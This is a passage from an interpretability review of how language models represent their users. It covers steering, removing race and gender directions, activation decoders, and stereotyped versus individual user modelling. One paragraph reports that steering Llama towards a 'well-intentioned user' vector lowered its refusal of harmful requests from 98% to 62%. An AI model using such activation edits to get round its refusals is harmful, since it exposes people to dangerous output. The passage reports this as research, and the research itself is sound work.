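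A forced choice also cannot measure the size of an effect. GPT-4 has to choose even if the two answers differ by one word, so a perfect score could come from small differences. Both answers are steered, so comparing them doesn't show how far either is from the model's unsteered answer.

A high score also does not show that the change is harmful. The questions included how to manage facial hair for a formal event and how to plan for retirement, and most people would want answers that suit their gender or age. GPT-4 may rely on stereotypes to identify an answer for a woman, which would make a more stereotyped answer more likely to count as a success.

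### Cues in matched conversations

Yan and colleagues started from the changes that a user's own words produce in a model's activations. They studied implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answer because of cues to an identity the user never stated. In their dialogues, a user might mention celebrating Kwanzaa or ask about playground games. Each dialogue had five exchanges, with one cue in each user turn. Each also had a matched neutral version, and both versions ended with a request for five film recommendations.

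The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs of dialogues for each. They measured how much the recommendations changed by the distance between numerical summaries of the films' plots, and by the increase in the share of films that GPT-4o labelled as associated with the cued group. A human annotator agreed with 93% of these labels for race but only 63% for age.

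They measured the change in the activations as

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

where *A* is the activation vector at the last token of the request and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. They averaged *s* over the ten layers that mattered most in an activation patching test, in which they copied the last token's activations from the cued run into the neutral run and measured the effect on the first word of the reply.

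Dialogues with a larger change in activations tended to have a larger change in recommendations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues to an Asian user in Llama-3-8B. For cues to a Black user, the correlations with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. Cues to a White user did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlations for those cues were at most 0.34.

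Some correlation is unsurprising, since the model computes its reply from these activations and the researchers chose the layers for their influence on the reply. Also, *s* measures how far the activations moved but not in which direction, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the model had assigned the user to a group. The patching test is stronger evidence that the activations matter, and it has an advantage over steering because it inserts only vectors that the model itself produced.

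When a dialogue contained cues to two attributes, the change in plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes when each attribute's cues appeared alone. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, because almost any difference in a dialogue can change one or two of the films listed, and adding two separate changes counts this background variation twice. A list of five films also has little room for two sets of associations.

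The activations combined more simply. The researchers approximated the change in activations when both cues were present by a weighted sum of the changes for each cue alone. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80; exact addition would make both 1. Across models, the sum left roughly 30% to 42% of the length of the combined change vector unexplained. The fit was much worse when the single-cue changes came from a different dialogue, so much of what the sum captured was specific to the conversation rather than a fixed code for "Black" or "female".

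### Removing a cue's direction

To test whether the recommendations depended on these changes, Yan and colleagues averaged the change for each attribute over many dialogues, scaled the result to a unit vector *v*, and edited the activations:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

With α = 1, this deletes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*. The researchers went up to α = 5, which reverses that part and makes it four times its original size, so the higher strengths effectively steer the model away from the group.

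They compared this with an instruction to ignore demographics, using three of the models and dialogues with two kinds of cue. The table shows some of the changes in the share of films associated with the attribute, in percentage points.

| Model | Cues in dialogue | Attribute removed | Exact removal | Best strength | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race, age | Race | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
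| Qwen3-8B | Race, gender | Race | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Race, gender | Gender | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race, gender | Race | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race, gender | Gender | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race, age | Age | +2.6 | +1.8 | −7.3 |

Editing the activations did at least as well as the instruction in 16 of 18 tests when judged by plots. The results were more mixed when judged by counts of associated films. The instruction sometimes made the results worse, but on Llama-3-8B it reduced gender and age associations that the edit did not reduce. The "best strength" figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength that gave the largest reduction in the same data used to calculate those figures.

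Exact removal gives the clearest evidence that models use their internal estimate of the user. In a rerun on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the share of race-associated films by 6.0 and 1.8 points, while an equally large edit along a random direction raised the share slightly. After exact removal, the model kept 76% to 89% of its original recommendations, and its scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by at most 0.6 points. At α = 5, the models kept only 39% to 59% of their recommendations, and a random edit also changed the plots noticeably.

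The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that the models use something the cues put into the activations, but it could represent a topic, a group or both. The paper does not claim that the models infer a user's identity. A film list that follows a conversation about Kwanzaa could lean towards Black cinema because of the topic alone. The neutral dialogues do not rule this out, because they lack both the cue's topic and its link to a group. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that probes for demographic attributes were weak on real conversations, which makes the topic explanation more plausible.

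### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed models' directions for race and gender while the models decided which job candidates to interview. The models were judging candidates rather than the user, so this is evidence about how models use demographic information in general. The researchers changed only the names and pronouns on real résumés, so any difference in interview rates had to come from those changes.

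Given a short job description and an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models the researchers edited treated the groups almost equally. Adding a description of the company's culture produced gaps despite the same instruction. With text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models tested, including commercial ones, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

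For each attribute, Karvonen and Marks found a unit direction *u* between the average activations for the two groups, using a separate set of artificial examples. They then edited the activations at every token and every layer:

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

Here *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. After the edit, every candidate has the same position along *u*. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them.

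The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Emory University or the historically Black Morehouse College. Colleges also differ in things like prestige and location, but the race direction came from other examples, so removing it would probably not have closed the gap if the models had been responding only to those differences.

But the edit had side effects. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the more realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising the lower group's rate to close even a 12-point gap would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

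A simpler method, setting the position along *u* to zero instead of the midpoint, worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint lies between the two groups of values that the model produces for real inputs, but zero may be far from both.

### Does steering reproduce what the model normally does?

The removal experiments are better evidence than Chen and colleagues' steering that a model normally uses a direction when it answers. Steering adds a vector, which shows only that the direction can change an answer. If removing the direction from ordinary activations changes the answer, then the answer depended on that direction, provided the edit does not disrupt the model in other ways.

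A steered model may compute the expected answer in an unusual way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on simple language tasks unrelated to users. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. The researchers shuffled the answers to the worked examples in the prompts, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and then added a steering vector, which made up for this. They compared the vector's effect with the effect of copying in activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones.

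| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in the correct prompt's activations | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Random vector of the usual size | 18% | Little or negative |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors built from task data worked at least as well as the right one, so the strong effect was not specific to the task. These results cover only two settings, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there, but they show that steering can succeed without recreating a state the model normally enters.

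Chen and colleagues examined this problem for age by plotting the activations. Steering along the reading probe's weights moved the activations outside the range seen in the role-played conversations, while steering along the control probe's weights, at a suitable strength, kept them inside it. This may be why the control probes worked better. However, the plot shows only two of the activations' 5,120 dimensions, at one layer, so the steered activations could still be unusual in other ways.

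Another possible explanation is that the control vectors encode information about the coming answer as well as the user. They come from activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to begin its reply. A vector for "female" could then represent "mention dresses" rather than the user's gender. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering as raising the odds that the output reflects a concept, which fits either interpretation.

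Some questions could help show whether steering changes the model's estimate of the user or only adds related words to its answers. If steering towards "female" changes the estimate, a request for clothes for the user's husband should still produce men's clothes. A model steered towards an upper-class user should recommend expensive hotels, but it should also warn that the user may earn too much to qualify for a means-tested benefit. A vector that only adds talk of luxury would not produce that warning.

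Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to track a changing state. They edited the activations that recorded the current state, without changing the visible text, and then gave the model its next move. In two versions of the task, the model applied the move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. The right result depended on the move, so an edit that simply made one answer more likely could not have produced these rates.

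Steering can also change more than the intended attribute. Llama-2-Chat, when steered towards a user with "some schooling", explained supply and demand with toys, kids and emoji. This suits a child better than an adult who left school early. The category covered elementary and middle school, so many of the role-played users were probably children, and the vector may encode youth as well as education. GPT-4 would still count such an answer as a success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the attributes were independent. Running the age probe on the education-steered activations would be a simple way to check whether steering also changed the model's estimate of age.

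Yan and colleagues measured spill-over directly and found that it depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, the edit that lowered gender-associated films by 16.9 points left race-associated films almost unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered race-associated films by 13.0 points but also lowered age-associated films by 10.4 points.

Steering can work on average but fail on particular inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that standard steering vectors shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. It attributes much of this to components that make up only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length. Steering along these components alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is less reliable when the examples used to build a vector differ from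 each other in inconsistent directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that success also varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

If changing the estimate at one strength doesn't affect the answers, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute. An effect seen at a very high strength is also weak evidence that the model normally uses it. The most informative strength is close to the actual difference between users. To test expertise, researchers would measure how far apart novices' and experts' messages lie along the vector, then shift the model's representation of a novice's message by that distance.

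## How can a model's own beliefs about its user be extracted?

To find out what a model assumes about its users, researchers need labels from the model rather than the users. Choi and colleagues use the model's revealed beliefs, while Holmov and colleagues use its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Both groups then look for the same information in the model's activations.

### Finding out what the answers presuppose

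To measure a revealed belief, Choi and colleagues ask the model a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. The researchers sample several answers and pass each one to a judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini. The judge chooses which value of the attribute the answer assumed, or "none of the above". It sees the options in several random orders, in case it favours a position in the list. The revealed belief is then a set of probabilities:

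p(a) = the judge's probability for value *a*, averaged over all answers and orders

Suppose half of the answers recommend a dress and the other half a suit. If the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, p(female) is 0.5.

The researchers used this procedure to build a dataset called SynthSys. It covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises, with 3 to 20 values each. Every example pairs a user's message with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The system prompt reveals the attribute, for instance by mentioning that the user is a mother of two.

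An example stayed in the dataset only if the value with the highest p(a) matched the system prompt and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than without the system prompt. The second condition removes cases in which the model would have given the same answer anyway, such as that the user is American. For Llama-3.1-70B, 109,514 of about 422,000 candidates passed, and for the 8B version 78,964 of about 399,000, so in most cases the answers did not clearly reflect what the system prompt specified.

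A model's beliefs about its user are harder to extract in real conversations, which contain subtler clues. The researchers used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had described themselves in a survey. When they asked the 8B model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Asking for a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user, or for the user's obituary, worked better. The researchers kept a conversation only if both responses indicated the same gender. They found no suitable requests for other attributes, or for the 70B model.

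A revealed belief therefore depends on the follow-up question as well as the conversation. If a story and an obituary imply different genders, the model may not have assumed either one before the request.

### Training a decoder to read the belief

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the type of activation decoder that Choi and colleagues use. The decoder takes a model's activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "What biases does the LLM have of the user?", and produces a written answer.

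Choi and colleagues start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record the original model's activations at the user's message and insert them into the copy in place of a row of question marks. They then fine-tune the copy to answer a question about the user with the answer that matches the revealed belief. They leave out the activations at the system prompt because the copy could read the attribute directly from them. Attention can still carry that information from the system prompt into the activations at the user's message.

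The training data left out six attributes, including gender, age group and religion, to test whether the decoder could still answer questions about them. It often could, and it also worked on conversations in other formats.

On PRISM, the 8B decoder identified users' real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real gender did, as expected if the decoder reads the model's assumption about the user. The comparison with the probe isn't entirely fair because each method had an advantage. The decoder saw the user's whole last message, while the probe saw only the five tokens that open the assistant's turn, but the probe was trained on PRISM conversations.

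For the 70B model, the decoder correctly identified the gender of 47% of users, which is no better than choosing between male and female at random. Two ways of asking the model directly got 26% and 6%. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. They also suspect that the 8B model answers such questions fairly well because it wasn't trained to refuse them, so the 70B model's low scores may partly reflect refusals to guess.

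### Why one layer is enough for reading but not for steering

Researchers can also use a decoder to steer the model. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "female". They then put the adjusted activations back into the original model and checked whether its answers changed.

The researchers compared a decoder that reads only layer 15 with one that reads every layer. The two read about equally well. Steering through the all-layer decoder usually changed the model's answers as intended, but steering through the one-layer decoder mostly changed only what the decoder reported. The researchers don't explain this difference, but there are at least two plausible explanations.

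An edit can fail to change the model's answer even at a layer where a decoder can read the attribute. One reason is that the model has several copies of the information. At each layer, attention lets the tokens of the reply draw on the activations of the user's message at that layer, so an edit at layer 15 doesn't change what the reply took from the message in the first 14 layers. A decoder needs only one good copy to read the attribute, but an edit has to change every copy that the answer depends on.

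This can't be the whole explanation. Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on the keys and values at every layer, the vectors that attention uses to pass information between tokens. That decoder read about as well as the others but could not be used to steer the model. The second possible cause is that each adjustment is chosen only for its effect on the decoder, so it may exploit quirks of the decoder that have no counterpart in the model.

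An experiment with neurons, the small units inside each layer, supports this second explanation. The researchers identified the neurons that most influenced the model when it filled in the user's country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened one country's neurons while the model read a message that pointed to a different country. As they strengthened the France neurons, for example, the model became more likely to give France as the user's country. The one-layer and all-layer decoders tracked these changes equally well, although neither had been trained on such edits. The one-layer decoder therefore picks up information that affects the model's answers, and the problem seems to be using it to search for an edit.

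### A user vector that can be read and rewritten

Holmov and colleagues train a representation for reading and steering at the same time, using a method they call belief self-distillation. It uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student, whose parameters stay fixed. The teacher is given the conversation, while the student is given only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high.

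Two matrices connect the copies. Matrix *A* compresses the teacher's activations at the last token of one layer, which are 4,096 numbers, into a user vector *v* of 128 numbers. Matrix *B* adds this vector to the student's activations:

v = A·h_teacher

h′_student = h_student + B·v

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. It aims to make the student's answers match those that the model gives when it sees both the conversation and the question:

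loss = Σₐ b(a) · ln( b(a) / b̂(a) )

Here b(a) is the probability that the model gives to value *a* after reading the conversation, and b̂(a) is the student's probability. The loss is zero if the two always agree. If the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income, and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.18. Because the student never sees the conversation, it can learn about this particular user only from the 128 numbers.

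Five of the 13 attributes are demographic, and the others concern the user's attitudes and behaviour. The researchers asked about each attribute in at least four versions, varying the wording and the position of the options. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions produced the most common answer, so what the researchers call a belief depends noticeably on how they ask.

The compression lost little information. Probes on the user vector predicted the model's answers with F1 scores at most 4 points lower than those of probes on the full activations. The gap was much larger for steering. To steer, the researchers took the difference between two average user vectors, such as those for "female" and "male", and added it to the model's activations through *B*. The table shows how often steering flipped the model's answers, averaged over 86 pairs of values.

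| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector has an advantage partly because *B* was trained for its effect on the answers to this kind of question, while the vectors from the full activations had no such training. Replacing *B* with a random matrix made steering less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, which confirms that the learned matrix matters. But this result doesn't show that the model normally passes information about its user through the same pathway.

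Steering with the user vector was also imprecise. On Llama, changing one attribute flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12, a higher rate than steering with the full activations achieved for the attribute it targeted. Some of these attributes may be linked in the model, so that changing one also changes others.

The vector appears to affect more than multiple-choice answers. In the researchers' examples, it changed the protagonist of a story and a film recommendation. On Llama, steering towards a well-intentioned user lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while random directions lowered it only to 87%.

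### The default user and the shared geometry

The user vectors that Holmov and colleagues extracted were very similar to each other. Their cosine similarity to the average vector was 0.89 to 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. At most about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length can therefore distinguish one user from another.

This average vector decodes to the male, European, middle-income default user, who also has no interest in politics, shows no strong emotion and means no harm. Of all these traits, the probes predicted only the lack of harmful intent with confidence (a probability of 0.98). A default like this could make a readout look more informative than it is, since a vector with hardly any information about the user would still decode to a complete profile.

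The three models come from different developers, but their user vectors are arranged similarly. Holmov and colleagues measured whether conversations that are close together in one model are also close together in another. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, pairs of models scored 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 for a random baseline.

They then looked for a rotation that lines up one model's vectors with another's, and applied it to the first model's vectors from conversations about which the two models had different beliefs. The second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation. The researchers did not report whether the rotated vector also changes the second model's answers.

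Holmov and colleagues conclude that the models represent users in compatible ways. However, the mix of ordinary chats and adversarial prompts in their data could account for part of the similarity. Any representation that separates these two kinds of text would produce a similar arrangement in all three models, even if it had nothing to do with users. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison on the ordinary chats alone.

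### Concepts and written descriptions

An activation decoder's answer is hard to check because nothing shows which part of the activations it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) addresses this by limiting the decoder's input. For each token, an encoder picks the 16 most active concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768 and passes only these to the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

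The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next words from the concepts. They then trained the decoder on SynthSys, leaving out gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder answered questions about gender and age about as accurately as a decoder that received all the activations.

People can then look up the concepts behind an answer. In one example, the system prompt described the user as a woman, and the active concepts included one for words such as "her" and "girl". For a male user, the relevant concepts were for the names Jeff and Luis, although neither name appeared in the prompt. These concepts are related to gender, but they don't specifically represent "the user is a man".

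Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no questions or labels. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation vector *h*. A second copy, the reconstructor, uses only this description to produce an estimate ĥ of the original vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the two:

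loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The vector should be harder to reconstruct from a description that leaves out something important about it. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions mention traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from context.

The researchers' most detailed case concerns a user's native language. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with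 a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Such data would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language. The Russian reply reveals a belief, as Choi and colleagues use the term, and the descriptions agree with it. But the descriptions could also reflect a plan to answer in Russian, which the verbalizer expressed as a fact about the user.

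### Does a decoder report the model's belief or its own?

An activation decoder is itself a language model, so it could work out from the activations what the user wrote and then make its own guess about the user. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this could explain many earlier results. On factual questions that researchers had used to test decoders, a LatentQA decoder for Llama answered 64% correctly, and so did the same Llama model when given the input text instead of the activations.

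Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people and tested whether a decoder that had never seen the biographies could read the facts from the model's activations. When people's countries fitted their names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the names and countries were made up. On the shuffled data, the answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, apparently because they were guesses based on the names.

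A decoder can also make the opposite mistake and report facts that the model never learned. The researchers trained a decoder on a set of invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never encountered them. It still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so those answers came from the decoder's own training.

This is a serious problem for claims about user models, because a decoder that starts as a copy of the model will tend to draw the same conclusions from the same text, including the same wrong ones. Agreement between the decoder and the model's revealed beliefs therefore can't show whether the decoder read the model's belief or reached the same conclusion itself. Holmov and colleagues' student model raises a similar question, since the 128 numbers might record only that the user writes informally and asks about homework, and the student might infer the user's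 age from this once it sees the question.

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three models with different secret words received the same chat formatting and user message. An autoencoder trained on the original model named the right word at 12% to 25% of the positions in this text. The word was not in the text, so the information must have come from the activations.

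Choi and colleagues' neuron experiment is a similar test for beliefs about users. They kept the user's message the same but strengthened the France neurons, which changed both the model's answer and the decoder's. A decoder that relied only on the user's words would not have changed its answer. However, the edit may have made the activations resemble those for a text about France, in which case the decoder could still have been inferring for itself who would write such a text.

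Autoencoders avoid one source of error because they aren't given a question that could suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a single activation vector gives the verbalizer less to reason from than a full conversation would. They concede that the verbalizer could still infer more than the activation contains, and they found that its descriptions often include false details about the text. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder initially trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

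In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions of a model's activations against known facts about authors. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of bloggers and the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations contain information about authors that the model doesn't use when asked directly.

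The autoencoder may also have made some inferences itself, using habits picked up from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model whose example descriptions it first learned from. The text did contain clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Neither longer training nor an improved autoencoder helped much with bloggers' age, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that Qwen's activations contain little information about it.

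Li and colleagues suggest a more decisive test, using inputs on which the decoder's underlying model and the model under study disagree. For user beliefs, this could be a conversation that one model attributes to a teenager and the other to an adult. If the decoder switches to the studied model's answer when it receives that model's activations, it is probably reporting that model's belief. The two models would have to be closely related, because decoders mostly failed when Li and colleagues applied them across model families. Researchers could create such a pair by fine-tuning a copy of a model to make different assumptions about its users.

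## Does the model apply stereotypes or learn about the individual?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot his gender and then asks for advice about designing clothes. Under individual modelling, the model would represent him as an individual and encode both facts. Under stereotype lookup, it would sort him into a group by surface cues, and might take him for a woman and answer accordingly because it associates clothing design with women. Many earlier results fit either explanation, including the film recommendations that shifted after cues to a user's race. The two explanations predict different behaviour in three situations.

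| Situation | Stereotype lookup | Individual modelling |
|---|---|---|
| The user contradicts a stereotype | The estimate moves to the group that fits the cues | The stated identity stays, and the interest becomes another fact about the user |
| Evidence builds up | Every further cue strengthens the group label | A cue counts only for what it adds to earlier ones |
| Two members of a group differ | They get much the same answers | Their answers differ where they do |

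A model could both apply stereotypes and learn about the individual. Group statistics are a reasonable starting point when the model has no other information about a user, but it should revise that estimate when it has better evidence.

### Stated identity against stereotyped topics

*Reading Between the Prompts* tests the first situation. The researchers used templates for the user's side of 14,000 conversations, so they controlled what the user revealed. The user introduces themselves, sometimes stating an age, gender, race or income group, and then asks for advice over six rounds. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users. The 404 stereotypical items come mostly from social science articles. In 7,500 of the conversations, the topics fit a different group from the one the user stated.

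The researchers ran the conversations on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and measured each model's estimate of the user in four ways. For the first two, they inserted the Harvard group's sentence about the user. They then used a linear probe, trained only on introductions, to predict the user's group or "no information", and checked which group's name had the lowest surprisal, meaning the highest probability as the next word. The other two measures used the model's answers to direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and to indirect questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as what to wear to a black tie wedding. The researchers counted an answer for a group if it mentioned only that group.

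The model's representation of a user's stated identity mostly lasted through six rounds of neutral topics. The table shows how often the probe still predicted the stated group at the end.

| Model | Age | Gender | Race | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 87% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 99% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| OLMo | 67% | 44% | 75% | 92% |

OLMo's 44% for gender probably understates what it retained, since the stated gender still had the lowest surprisal in 90% of those conversations.

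When users didn't state their identity, stereotypical topics shifted the model's estimate of it. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%, and for OLMo it stayed at zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly, but some indirect answers reflected it. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. This answer presupposes an Asian user, though Llama may also have been continuing the conversation's topics.

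The probe's absolute figures should be read with caution. After neutral topics, Gemma's probe predicted "male" 61% of the time and "female" 36%, so it almost never chose "no information" even when the user had revealed nothing. It was trained only on introductions, which are quite different from a conversation about bread. The change from neutral to stereotypical topics is more informative than the figures for either kind of topic alone.

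Stereotypical topics could also override what the user had said. The table shows some cases where the two conflicted, with the percentage of probe predictions and indirect answers that matched each group.

| Model | Stated group | Group the topics fit | Probe: stated | Probe: topics | Answers: stated | Answers: topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Female | Male | 55.0 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 6.1 |
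| Llama | Male | Female | 60.6 | 28.6 | 63.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama | White | Asian | 43.1 | 54.2 | 79.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemma | Male | Female | 55.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 8.6 |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Female | 37.1 | 59.8 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic | 23.9 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 |

Forgetting doesn't explain the 38.6% for Llama, because the probe predicted "male" for only 0.4% of women who discussed neutral topics. But the answers changed much less than the probe's predictions. For Black users who discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, Gemma's probe predicted "Hispanic" three times as often as "Black". Yet when these users asked about things like authors from their ethnic background, Gemma's answers named only Black people 46% of the time and only Hispanic people 2% of the time. If the model had replaced the user's stated group with a new one, its answers should have matched the new group. The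 probe may have been detecting the topics themselves.

Stereotypes most clearly overrode users' gender in Gemma's answers to non-binary users. When these users discussed stereotypically female topics, 26% of the indirect answers treated them as female, about twice the rate after neutral topics.

### How weak cues can outweigh a statement

A user's own statement should be hard to outweigh, and Bayes' rule shows how a model could still go wrong. In terms of odds, the rule is:

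odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | woman) / P(cue | man)

Suppose a user says he is a man, and this leaves odds of 1 to 99 that the user is a woman, to allow for jokes and shared accounts. The user then mentions a hobby that is four times as common among women as among men. The odds rise to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%, so this one cue is far from enough to outweigh the statement.

Now suppose he mentions six such hobbies, and the model treats them as independent. It multiplies the odds by 4 six times, and 4⁶ = 4,096. The odds that he is a woman become 4,096 to 99, or a probability of 98%. The hobbies start to outweigh the statement at the fourth one, when the odds reach 256 to 99, or 72%.

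Multiplying by 4 each time is correct only if one hobby tells you nothing about the others once you know the person's gender. In fact, interests come in clusters. A man who designs clothes is more likely than other men to sew and to follow fashion, so these hobbies add little evidence about his gender once he has mentioned the first. The correct factor for each cue takes the earlier ones into account:

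P(cueᵢ | woman, earlier cues) / P(cueᵢ | man, earlier cues)

If the first hobby has a factor of 4 and each of the other five has a factor of only 1.2, the combined factor is 4 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 10. The odds are then about 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, so the statement still outweighs all six hobbies. The override in this example comes from counting correlated cues as if they were independent.

Nobody has shown that language models make this mistake. Llama's "Asian" predictions rose over the conversation when users stated nothing, but a correct calculation would also make them rise. A better test would compare six questions about the same hobby with six about unrelated hobbies that fit the same stereotype. If the model allows for the overlap, the first set should shift its estimate much less.

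### Steering back to the stated group

The researchers also tried to correct the estimates by steering with the probe's weights, as the Harvard group had done, and steering towards the stated group usually worked. For men who discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only men or male pronouns rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in which Gemma treated them as women fell from 9% to zero. The method worked less well for non-binary users of Llama, whose stated gender appeared alone in slightly fewer answers than before steering.

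As with the Harvard group's steering, the vectors may only have made words for men more likely, without correcting the model's estimate of the user. The method also requires someone to supply the right group.

For users who had not stated their identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", which generally failed. For example, Llama's indirect answers treated users with stereotypically Hispanic interests as Hispanic 42% of the time, up from 34% without steering. This may be because the "no information" examples were bare greetings, and making the activations more like those for a greeting does not necessarily remove what the model has inferred from later messages. There may also be no direction for "unknown", if it only means that the evidence for every group is weak.

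### Stated race and unintended hints

Tailoring an answer to a user's group is sometimes appropriate. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" to a request probably wants the model to take their race into account. A user who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities hasn't asked for this.

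The researchers sent about 120,000 artificial requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to seven chatbots, all now several generations old. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, and some used features of a dialect. For each set of recommendations, the researchers averaged the share of residents or students who belonged to the user's race.

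Stating a race strongly shifted recommendations towards places with more people of that race, except for White users, whose recommendations barely changed. Mentioning interests associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. Users who gave no sign of their race got recommendations much like those for White users, so leaving race out did not make the recommendations neutral.

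The researchers then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

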